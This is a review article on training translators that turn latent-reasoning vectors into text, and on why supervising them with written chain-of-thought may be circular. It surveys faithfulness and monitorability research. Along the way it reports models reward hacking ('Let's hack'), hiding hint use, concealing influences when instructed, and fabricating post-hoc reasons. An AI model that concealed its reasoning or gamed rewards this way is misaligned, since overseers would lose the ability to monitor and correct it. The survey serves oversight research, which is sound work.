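# Training translators of latent reasoning on written chain-of-thought: the circularity problem and other sources of supervision

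## Latent reasoning and the models trained to translate it

Latent reasoning is computation that a language model carries out in vectors (long lists of numbers) over several steps before it answers. Most current models write such steps out in words. Working in vectors takes fewer steps, and some researchers hope it will prove more powerful than writing, but it leaves nothing for a person to read. Researchers have therefore trained translators, which are models, or modules attached to a model, that take the vectors as input and write about them in ordinary language. Papers also call them decoders, verbalizers or explainers. How much to trust a translator depends on its training text, which is usually reasoning that a language model wrote out in words.

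### From written steps to vectors

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden state. An output layer scores every token in the vocabulary against that vector, the model picks one, and the chosen token becomes the next input. A model with a chain of thought uses this loop to write intermediate steps before its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, set the process out as a probability. Given a prompt $x$, the model writes reasoning tokens $c = (c_1, \dots, c_T)$ and then answer tokens $y = (y_1, \dots, y_M)$:

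$$p(c, y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) \times \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(y_m \mid x, c, y_{<m})$$

Here $c_{<t}$ stands for the reasoning tokens before the $t$-th. Each reasoning token depends on the prompt and the reasoning so far. Each answer token depends on the prompt, the whole chain of thought and the answer so far.

A latent reasoning model replaces $c$ with vectors $z_1$ to $z_K$, where $K$ is smaller than $T$. After the prompt, a marker token switches the model into latent mode. The model computes a hidden state as usual, but it picks no token. The hidden state itself, sometimes after a small transformation, goes back in as the next input. After $K$ rounds a second marker ends latent mode, and the model writes its answer:

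$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(y_m \mid x, z, y_{<m})$$

The first product drops out because the model no longer chooses among reasoning tokens. Each $z_k$ is a latent state, which many papers call a continuous thought or a latent token.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a model of this kind, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic word problems. When they trained the model to reason wholly in latent states from the start, it solved 14.4% of the problems, compared with 16.5% when they trained it to answer immediately. So they first trained it on complete written solutions, then replaced the written steps one at a time, starting with the first and using two latent states for each, until no written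 steps remained. Trained this way, the model solved 34.1% of the problems, compared with 42.9% with written reasoning, but it produced only about 8 tokens per problem instead of 25.

The training loss in that procedure covers only the text that comes after the latent states. As Hao and colleagues point out, it rewards whatever helps to predict that text and does not push a latent state to compress the written step it replaced. A latent state could do well under this loss by holding the same number as the deleted step or some other useful information, so translating it may not recover that step.

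Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dropped the stages and had a single model play two parts. As teacher, the model learns to write the chain of thought and the answer. As student, it passes through six latent states and then gives the answer. A third term in the training ties the two together at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", where the student's hidden states at every layer have to come close to the teacher's. The full loss is a weighted sum:

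$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}$$

The last term, for "knowledge distillation", measures the gap between the teacher's and student's hidden states at the colon. The idea is that the written steps have already shifted the teacher's hidden states by that point, and the student must reach the same states using vectors. GPT-2 solved 43.7% of the GSM8k problems with this term and 24.5% without it, compared with 44.1% with written reasoning. Shen and colleagues also found that they had to cut the last step from the teacher's written chain. Otherwise the teacher could copy that step's result straight into its answer, and its hidden state at the colon would carry little of the reasoning.

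Both methods therefore need written solutions for training, but neither specifies what any single latent state should contain. In Coconut, the written steps influence the latent states through the text that follows those states, and in CODI they do so through one token near the end.

Looped, or recurrent-depth, models do extra computation by running the same block of layers several times before each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, trained without any special reasoning data. Looped models still emit tokens, so they can write a visible chain of thought while doing a great deal of computation that doesn't appear in it.

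### Why overseers want a readable trace

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents. Written reasoning helps with all three. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes monitors that automatically read a model's chain of thought and flag anything that looks suspicious. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training reward, and models that fell for instructions planted in a web page have written that they were following the page. Reading the chain can also show that a test was broken, or that the model had recognised it as a test.

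In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through the layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only through a token that the model has written. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the hidden state itself returns to the first layer, so the model may not need to write out any of its working. Korbak and colleagues regard written reasoning as an extra layer of protection that a change of architecture could remove. They do not treat it as complete even in ordinary models, because a harmless-looking chain is weak evidence of safety when the task is easy enough to do without one.

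Developers have begun to face this choice in commercial models. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described AI safety experts' alarm at reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticised the original news story for causing undue alarm. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, but according to The Stack, the company was confident that architectural changes had not caused the drop. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka noted that reusing layers does not in itself suppress a visible chain of thought. He said that a model that loops more may need fewer written tokens, but so may a bigger model. OpenAI says that keeping written reasoning useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research.

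### Getting information out of a latent state

The easiest way to read a vector is to use the model's existing output layer, which requires no extra training. Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, scores every token in the vocabulary against the latent state, just as the model would when choosing its next token, and lists the highest-scoring ones.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes an example that shows the method at its best. GPT-2 with Coconut training is asked how long Carmen took to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 3 and 10 are near the top of the list for the first latent state, and 30 is at the top for the second. The numbers 5 and 8 appear at the fourth state, 40 is at the top for the fifth, and 70, the correct answer, appears after the last. The sequence readily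 suggests 3 × 10 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, but the reader has to infer most of this arithmetic, and the lists also contain "whereas" and an end-of-text marker.

Shen and colleagues measured how often this works for CODI. On problems the model answered correctly, the five top-scoring tokens yielded the expected intermediate results 97.1% of the time when the solution had one step, and 75.0% when it had three. These scores are good, but they measure agreement with a reference solution and exclude problems the model got wrong. There is also some doubt about whether the output layer should be used this way. Coconut is never trained to predict a next token at a latent position, and Hao and colleagues say that a latent state "is not intended to be mapped back to language space", although the calculation is possible.

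A trained translator takes one or more latent states and writes a phrase or a sentence, so a reader gets "10 × 3 = 30" instead of having to assemble it from a list of words. The decoder of a system called SIM-CoT, for instance, learns to reproduce the $k$-th written step of a solution from the $k$-th latent state. But because a translator has been trained on language, it can write a sensible step of arithmetic whether or not the latent states contain one.

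Another approach is to produce a score instead of text. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors and outputs a score for one property. Ferreira and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model had relied on a hint in its prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. They ran the model with and without the hint and labeled the cases in which the hint changed the answer to the hinted one, so the labels didn't depend on written reasoning. However, a probe can detect only a property that someone chose in advance, while a translator might, in principle, reveal something that nobody was looking for.

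### Faithful, plausible and monitorable

Suppose an office manager hires the owner's nephew because the owner asked, then writes a memo explaining the choice. If the manager praises the nephew's skill with spreadsheets, the memo is plausible, because that sounds like a sensible reason to hire him. If the manager writes that the owner asked, the memo is faithful. If the manager praises the spreadsheet skills but also mentions that the owner telephoned about the shortlist on Tuesday, the memo still gives the wrong reason, but it is monitorable for favouritism because an auditor could investigate the call.

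The first two terms have a settled use in research on explaining AI systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation is an approximation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that it doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful or whether the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge will act on it.

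Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how reliably a monitor can infer a property of interest from the reasoning text, and notes that a chain of thought can allow this without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer. Monitorability has to be assessed for a specific property, because a chain of thought that reveals one property may not reveal another. The result also depends on both the monitor and the model.

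Researchers can measure monitorability because it concerns a named property. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) put a user's guess at the answer into the prompt and had a second model judge whether the written reasoning revealed the guess's influence. When they told a small looped model to conceal the guess and raised the number of loops from four to eight, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. The score did not fall consistently on questions about health and safety. They found no evidence that looped models are in general less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

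### The missing labels

Training a translator requires pairs of latent states and labels, where a label is the text the translator should write for that state. The latent states are easy to collect, but true labels do not exist, because nobody can look at $z_3$ and say what it means, and anyone who could would not need a translator. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point about explanations in general: if people understood the model, they would not need the explanation, and for similar reasons there is no supervision for faithfulness. Written reasoning is a convenient substitute. Latent reasoning models like Coconut and CODI already come with a lot of it, and its steps can be matched one by one to the latent states. The usual arithmetic set contains 385,000 examples that earlier researchers produced by prompting GPT-4, so those labels do not come from the model under study. Written reasoning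 is also unreliable, because models leave out things that influenced them and give reasons that did not. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a text generator trained on written explanations has "no faithfulness guarantee", however plausible its output. A translator trained on such labels may learn to write what a chain of thought for the problem would contain, with the same omissions and invented reasons, regardless of what the latent states encode. If it does, using it to find out what the model was doing is circular.

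## What written reasoning leaves out or invents

Written reasoning has three main defects that a translator could learn from its labels. The text may omit something that changed the answer. The model may settle on an answer first and write the reasons afterwards. It may also do useful computation that never appears in the text. These defects are not always present, and on hard problems the model often relies heavily on the text to reach its answer.

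### Cues that go unmentioned

Researchers usually look for omissions with a hint test, in which they ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues established the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased the prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. This shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned the bias.

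In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues later ran hint tests on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is complete. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

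Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint drove the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The exact figures depend on the grading method, since three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

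The choice of which text to use as a label also matters. Many reasoning models produce a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 hint-driven cases. The thinking text alone mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, the answer text alone in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. These counts rely on keywords, so a mention is not necessarily an admission that the hint changed the answer. Still, labels taken from the answer text would omit the hint about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-eighth for the thinking text.

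Omissions also occur without the artificial setup of a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary questions and found systematic biases that the reasoning did not mention. They also found models using plainly illogical shortcuts to simplify problems. Reasoning models did better than others but still had both faults.

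### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model may already have settled on its answer when it starts writing its chain of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asking for an answer, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. In one example, the model was clearly using the text. The problem said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

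The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The low rates show only that the model rarely needed the text to reach its answer on those questions. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the fact may still be faithful, since a model could settle on an answer and then explain correctly how it got there.

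In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its hidden states partway through the reasoning. They also had a second language model read the same partial text and identify which answer, if any, the first had reached. On MMLU questions, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than the second model could. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe put more than 90% probability on the same option from the first step onward.

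An early answer can also lead a model to invent its reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a direction in the hidden states that predicted the answer before the model had written any reasoning, and pushing the hidden states along it changed the answer. When they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes made up facts that would support that answer, and sometimes gave true facts from which the answer did not follow. Quite often the facts were false and the answer did not follow from them either.

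The text may also matter more at some points than at others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took worked solutions, corrupted one step (for example, by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32) and deleted everything after it. They then measured the model's margin, $LD$, which is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the best wrong one, scaled so that different models are comparable. Their measure is the percentage of the margin that the corruption removes:

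$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

On GSM8k arithmetic, corrupting the written reasoning cut the margin of Llama and DeepSeek models by about 96% on average, so their answers depended heavily on the written steps. A Gemma model solved 99% of a set of logic puzzles, but its score was −52.5, meaning that corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer.

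Ye and colleagues conclude that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps add little or do harm. But the peak varied more than that in their results. It came at step 5 of 8 for one model on arithmetic, and at the last of 16 steps for two models on the logic puzzles. Because they deleted the later steps, a low score near the end could also mean that the earlier steps had already supplied enough information. They tested three models of at most 9 billion parameters on 100 examples per task, so their results are better evidence that influence is uneven than that it fades at a fixed point.

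### Computation that never reaches the text

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with strings of dots. The dots produced no gain in accuracy, which suggests that the model needed more than extra tokens in which to compute.

Some newer models benefit from meaningless text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models answer arithmetic problems without written reasoning, either immediately or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The numbers were the same for every problem, so they carried no information about it. With them, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with several operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on the first task and almost nothing on the second, where it was already at 96%. Several other models gained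 nothing on either task.

The gain from filler is small compared with the gain from written reasoning, and not all of it comes from hidden work on the problem. In one setting, the model that Baherwani and colleagues studied most closely still benefited from filler when they blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. The filler may only have changed how the model distributed its attention. Still, at least some models can answer more questions correctly with filler, even though nothing they write explains the improvement.

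### When the text does the work

*Reasoning Theater* found a smaller gap between the probe and the reader of the text on GPQA, where the questions are harder, than on MMLU. Boppana and colleagues measured this gap as the average difference in how quickly the two improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA, so on the hard questions the text kept pace with what the model had worked out. For GPT-OSS the gap shrank less, from 0.435 to 0.227. Passages in which a model backtracked or reconsidered were about twice as common when the probe's confidence had not been high throughout, which suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty.

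Changing the thinking text can also change the answer directly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into that text and measured how often the final list of answers still included an item the model would normally name. For DeepSeek-R1, the stronger hints cut that rate by a median of 88 percentage points across 46 queries.

Results like these support an argument that Emmons and colleagues made in 2025: monitoring fails mainly when a model could have answered without its chain of thought, and works when the chain is necessary. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, put this to the test with medical diagnosis. They gave Qwen3-8B a patient's details, removed one detail at a time and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought to estimate how often the model still reached the correct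 diagnosis. Let $p_1$ be the rate with the detail and $p_0$ the rate without it. At least this fraction of the correct answers must have depended on the detail:

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

If $\pi$ is the fraction of those correct answers whose reasoning actually uses the detail, the monitorability score is $M = \min(1, \pi / R)$. This matches a measure that Guan and colleagues had proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's age and 40% without it. Then age mattered in at least 20% of its correct answers, so $R$ is 0.2. If the reasoning uses age in only 5% of its correct answers, $M$ is $0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25$.

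Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning first. On thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, yet the scores for both were close to zero. Adding the detail only after the model had settled on a diagnosis produced 7% and 14% of the full effect. Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the reasoning, although the reasoning almost never acknowledged it. This means a label can omit an influence even when the model needed the written reasoning to reach its answer. Emmons and colleagues may still be right about behaviour that takes many consecutive steps of planning, where Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work.

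Some of the evidence for unfaithfulness is also weaker than it looks. To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and treated a match as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) corrected this measure for models that favour certain answer letters. The corrected score rose with accuracy, and a linear fit explained 74% of its variation. A model that can answer correctly without a chain of thought will give the same answer with one, so the measure may reflect accuracy more than faithfulness.

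*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used a benchmark in which people had marked unfaithful reasoning, and 69% of the reasoning they marked accompanied wrong answers. Using wrong answers alone to identify unfaithful reasoning worked at least as well as any of the purpose-built metrics tested, though a language model prompted to act as judge did better. Filtering out wrong answers would therefore remove many bad labels, but it would leave the cases in which a model reaches the right answer and misreports why.

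Unfaithful text can still be useful to a monitor. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, as Fu and colleagues describe them, a monitor tries to spot reward hacking on coding tasks with no legitimate solution. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites Guan and colleagues' finding that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. This fits with Chen's finding that unfaithful chains were longer, because a long text gives a monitor more clues even if its explanation is wrong. A translator's output has this advantage only if the clues come from the vectors and not from the translator's training text.

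### What remains in the vectors

A better translator could correct an omission only if the vectors it reads contain the missing information, which they often do for hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ran hint tests on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For two types of hint, they discarded every response whose reasoning mentioned the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning still identified the option the hint had favoured more than 86% of the time in the Qwen and Gemma models, compared with 20–25% for guessing. Llama's rate was lower but well above chance.

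The probes also recovered hints that the models had not followed, so finding a hint in a vector does not prove that it changed the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained other probes to separate answers that the hint had changed from answers that merely agreed with it, using the model's answer without the hint to tell which was which. These probes beat GPT-5-nano, a small language model given the whole text, when applied after the reasoning, and did about as well when applied before the reasoning began.

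The vector's position in the reasoning also matters. In one middle layer of Qwen, a probe recovered the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but its accuracy fell close to chance in between. A translator might therefore be unable to recover the hint from a vector taken midway through the reasoning.

Early answers also leave traces, and the steering experiment by Cox and colleagues indicates that models use them. These traces may not fit in a single vector. Boppana and colleagues got near-chance results from simple probes that read one position at a time, and succeeded only with probes that combined many positions.

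The evidence on unwritten computation is less clear. Baherwani and colleagues could predict the answer to a counting task better from Qwen3-235B's vectors at filler positions than from the same model without filler, but they could not show that the model used this information. Ye and colleagues found that probes could read the depth of nested brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, even though the model itself got none of the bracket problems right. A translator could therefore report the depth correctly and still give a misleading account of the model's answer.

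Nobody has yet shown that influences like the patient's sex in the thyroid cases leave a trace that a translator could read. Bürger and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but one possibility they consider is that such a detail slightly biases many steps that are mainly about something else. All these experiments used models that reason in words, so they do not establish that the latent states of a model like Coconut or CODI hold the same information.

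## How translators are trained on written reasoning

The latent states of a model like Coconut or CODI may hold influences that written reasoning leaves out, but a translator will learn to report them only if its training rewards that. During training, the translator writes text for a latent state, a loss measures how poorly the text matches a label, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. SIM-CoT, Heima and SELR all train translators this way. They differ in what the translator receives besides the latent state, and in whether training changes only the translator or also the model that does the latent reasoning (the reasoner). All three take their labels from existing datasets of worked solutions, so the reasoner whose latent states are being translated did not write the labels.

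### A decoder trained together with the reasoner

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, examined a training failure in Coconut. Its accuracy generally improved as they added latent states, up to the fourth, but adding a fifth could make it collapse to 12.5%. In the failed model, the latent states were nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.21 between them, compared with 28.34 in a successful run with five. Projecting them onto the vocabulary produced mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as + and −, so information about which operations to perform had apparently been lost. Wei and colleagues concluded that each latent state needed its own training target.

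They added a decoder, which is a second language model with the same architecture as the reasoner. It receives one latent state, $z_k$, and learns to write $s_k$, the $k$-th step of the written solution. It does not receive the question or the other latent states. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{n_k} \log p_\phi(s_{k,t} \mid z_k, s_{k,<t})$$

where $s_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of step $k$, $n_k$ is the number of tokens in that step, and $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights. The loss is high when the decoder gives the label's tokens a low probability. Wei and colleagues add it to the reasoner's usual loss on the final answer, with two constants to set the balance:

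$$L = \lambda_{\text{step}} L_{\text{step}} + \lambda_{\text{ans}} L_{\text{ans}}$$

Since the reasoner produces $z_k$, the step loss changes the weights of both the reasoner and the decoder. The optimiser can reduce this loss by making the decoder better at reading $z_k$, or by making the reasoner put more of the written step into $z_k$.

The labels come from an equations-only version of GSM8k-Aug, the arithmetic dataset that Coconut and CODI also use. One solution is 12 × 3 = 36, 9 × 2 = 18, 17 × 2 = 34, 36 + 18 + 34 = 88. The three multiplications are independent, so a model could do them in any order or all at once, but the labels assign each one to a particular latent state.

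The extra supervision raised the accuracy of GPT-2 with Coconut training from 36.6% to 44.8% on GSM8k, slightly above the 42.7% that Wei and colleagues got with written reasoning. With CODI, it raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on GPT-2, but by 3.4 points on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

Once training is over, the reasoner answers questions without the decoder, so running it takes no more computation than before. Anyone who wants to read the latent states can reattach the decoder. In one published example, a problem about 120 watermelons, the decoder writes 0.3 × 120 = 36, then 120 − 36 = 84, then ¾ × 84 = 63, and finally 84 − 63 = 21, the correct answer. Any remaining latent states repeat the answer, and Wei and colleagues omit them from their illustrations. Such examples are their main evidence that the decoder makes the reasoning visible, though Ferreira and colleagues have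 since tested it independently.

### Decoders trained on a frozen reasoner

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the other approach in *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* with Heima, a system that answers questions about images. Their starting model writes out its reasoning in three stages: a task summary, an image caption, and the reasoning itself. They trained it to replace each stage with one special token, starting with the summary. Average accuracy across six benchmarks fell from 61.1% to 58.0%, and on one of them the typical response shrank from 181 tokens to 13.

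The special token for a stage is the same for every question, so it carries no information about the problem. Heima's decoders instead read the hidden state at the token's position, which does vary. Coconut feeds that final hidden state back in as the next input, whereas Heima feeds in the special token, and later positions draw on what the model's layers computed in producing that state. The decoders therefore read a vector closely related to the information the model uses next, but not that information itself.

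Shen, Wang and colleagues then froze the reasoner and trained a separate decoder for each stage, starting from a text-only Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each decoder receives the hidden state and a prompt containing the question and an instruction to explain the thinking at that stage. It has no access to the image and is trained to produce the dataset's text for the same stage.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, evaluated the decoders by rating how similar their output was to the dataset's text, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for nearly identical. Summaries averaged 4.1, reasoning 3.2 and captions 2.7. The high score for summaries is weak evidence about the hidden states, because a summary depends mainly on the question, as the paper acknowledges, and the decoder already has it.

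Captions are a better test because the decoder cannot see the picture. Shen, Wang and colleagues argue that when it mentions key visual features, the hidden states must encode them. This is reasonable for details that nobody could guess, but the questions reveal a lot about the picture. One benchmark question asks what is to the left of the laptop on the right desk, so a decoder could write about desks and a laptop without using the hidden state. Comparing its output with what it writes when given the same question and a hidden state from another image would show how much the right hidden state contributes. The abstract of the paper's 2026 revision describes the information lost in compression as minimal, but the original caption score doesn't support so strong a claim, since a 3 on the rating scale already means that the two texts have notable discrepancies.

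An advantage of freezing the reasoner is that training Heima's decoders could not add anything to the hidden states. If a decoder outputs a detail it could not have guessed or taken from the question, the hidden state must already have held it. SIM-CoT does not support the same inference about an ordinary Coconut model, because its step loss trains the reasoner to store the written steps. Finding those steps afterwards partly confirms that the training worked. An investigator auditing an existing model needs a translator trained as in Heima, with the reasoner frozen, because retraining the model would change what is being audited.

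Joint training may still be a good way to build a new model that is easier to oversee, provided the reasoner uses the steps it stores. SIM-CoT's accuracy gains are some evidence that it does, but they could also come from keeping the latent states distinct, which was the method's purpose. The average distance between those states rose to 32.81 with SIM-CoT, higher than in the successful Coconut run. Because the total loss is just the sum of two terms, the reasoner could also store the written step in one part of the vector, where the decoder can read it, and compute its answer from another part.

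### One model that reasons and decodes

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), which trains a single model to produce latent states, answer from them and, when asked, turn them into text, so it needs no separate decoder. The model produces its latent states in the same way as Coconut.

Training combines an answer loss with one of two decoding losses. For a prompt $x$, latent states $z_1$ to $z_K$ and a correct answer $y$, the answer loss is

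$$L_{\text{ans}} = -\frac{1}{|y|} \log p(y \mid x, z_{1:K})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. To decode, the same model starts afresh with a fixed instruction $d$, which asks for the reasoning encoded in the vectors that follow. The full-chain loss gives it all the latent states and trains it to write the entire written solution $c$:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\frac{1}{|c|} \log p(c \mid d, z_{1:K})$$

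The single-step loss gives it one latent state and trains it to write the corresponding step:

$$L_{\text{single}} = -\frac{1}{|s_i|} \log p(s_i \mid d, z_i)$$

The single-step loss uses one step of the solution, picked at random in each round of training. Zhao and colleagues got the best results on arithmetic by making each step twice as likely to be picked as the one before it. In a three-step solution, the last step comes up four times as often as the first.

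The single-step loss requires one latent state for each written step, whereas the full-chain loss lets the model spread the solution over the states in any way. For their best arithmetic model, Zhao and colleagues train first with the single-step loss and then switch to six latent states and the full-chain loss. A reader of that model's output gets a complete solution but cannot tell which latent state supplied which step. For images, they use the single-step loss throughout because every example in the image dataset has the same three stages.

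Neither loss conditions decoding on the prompt $x$. Zhao and colleagues hide the question, and any image, from the model while it decodes, so that the latent states have to carry everything the explanation needs. This prevents the decoder from taking details from the question, as Heima's decoders could. But it also rewards the model for copying the question into its latent states. If those states hold the distances and speeds from a travel problem, a model that can do arithmetic could work out the steps during decoding, whether or not it had worked them out before answering. The same could happen with SIM-CoT's decoder, which also never receives the question.

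With SELR, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 42.5% of GSM8k problems, compared with 30.8% with Coconut and 64.1% with written reasoning. On the image benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 63.7% with the full-chain loss and 61.5% with the answer loss alone. The original model averaged 62.9%.

| | SIM-CoT | Heima | SELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decoder receives | One latent state | One hidden state and the question | One latent state or all of them, with a fixed instruction |
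| Target text | The matching equation | The matching stage | One step, or the whole solution |
| Weights that the decoding loss changes | Decoder and reasoner | Decoder only | The single shared model |
| What runs to answer a question | Reasoner | Reasoner | Shared model |
| What runs to read the states | The training decoder | Three separate decoders | Shared model, in a second pass |

### Whose reasoning the labels contain

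These systems all learn from reasoning text that existed before the reasoner produced the corresponding latent states, not from the reasoner's own chain of thought. SIM-CoT and the arithmetic version of SELR use GSM8k-Aug, whose solutions came from GPT-4, a much larger model than any of the reasoners. Heima and the image version of SELR use LLaVA-CoT-100k, a set of about 100,000 image questions with reasoning annotations, which *LLaVA-CoT* (2024) introduced to train an earlier model.

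Heima comes closest to using the model's own words. Its reasoner began as the LLaVA-CoT model, which had already learned from this dataset to write summaries, captions and reasoning in the same style. The labels therefore resemble text the model would once have written, although they are not what it wrote about any particular question.

On arithmetic, CODI's teacher learns from GPT-4's equations, so it is not another exception, even though teacher and student are the same model. SIM-CoT uses the same labels whether it builds on CODI or Coconut.

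People can also write the labels. For multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Ferreira and colleagues trained CODI and SIM-CoT on ECQA, a dataset in which human annotators explained the answers and listed facts that support the correct option and facts that rule out the others. Ferreira and colleagues kept only the supporting facts and treated each sentence as one step, which made the chains short and similar in form to the arithmetic ones. If a model reached its answer by eliminating the other options, no label would describe what it did.

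The source of the text affects what a translator learns. To train on a model's own chain of thought, researchers could have the model answer each question twice, once in words and once in latent states, and use the words as labels for the states. The translator would then learn what the model tends to write about its own reasoning, including its omissions and inventions. The two runs might also reach the answer in different ways, and then even a faithful chain of thought from the written run would be the wrong label for the latent states.

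A translator trained on dataset text learns what a good solution looks like. For the problem about Carmen's crosswords and sudokus, the label would be the same three equations for every model that answered 70, however it got there. A model that answered 65 would get the same label, though a correct solution can't fully explain a wrong answer. Since the datasets contain worked solutions that lead to correct answers, the translator gets little or no training in describing mistakes.

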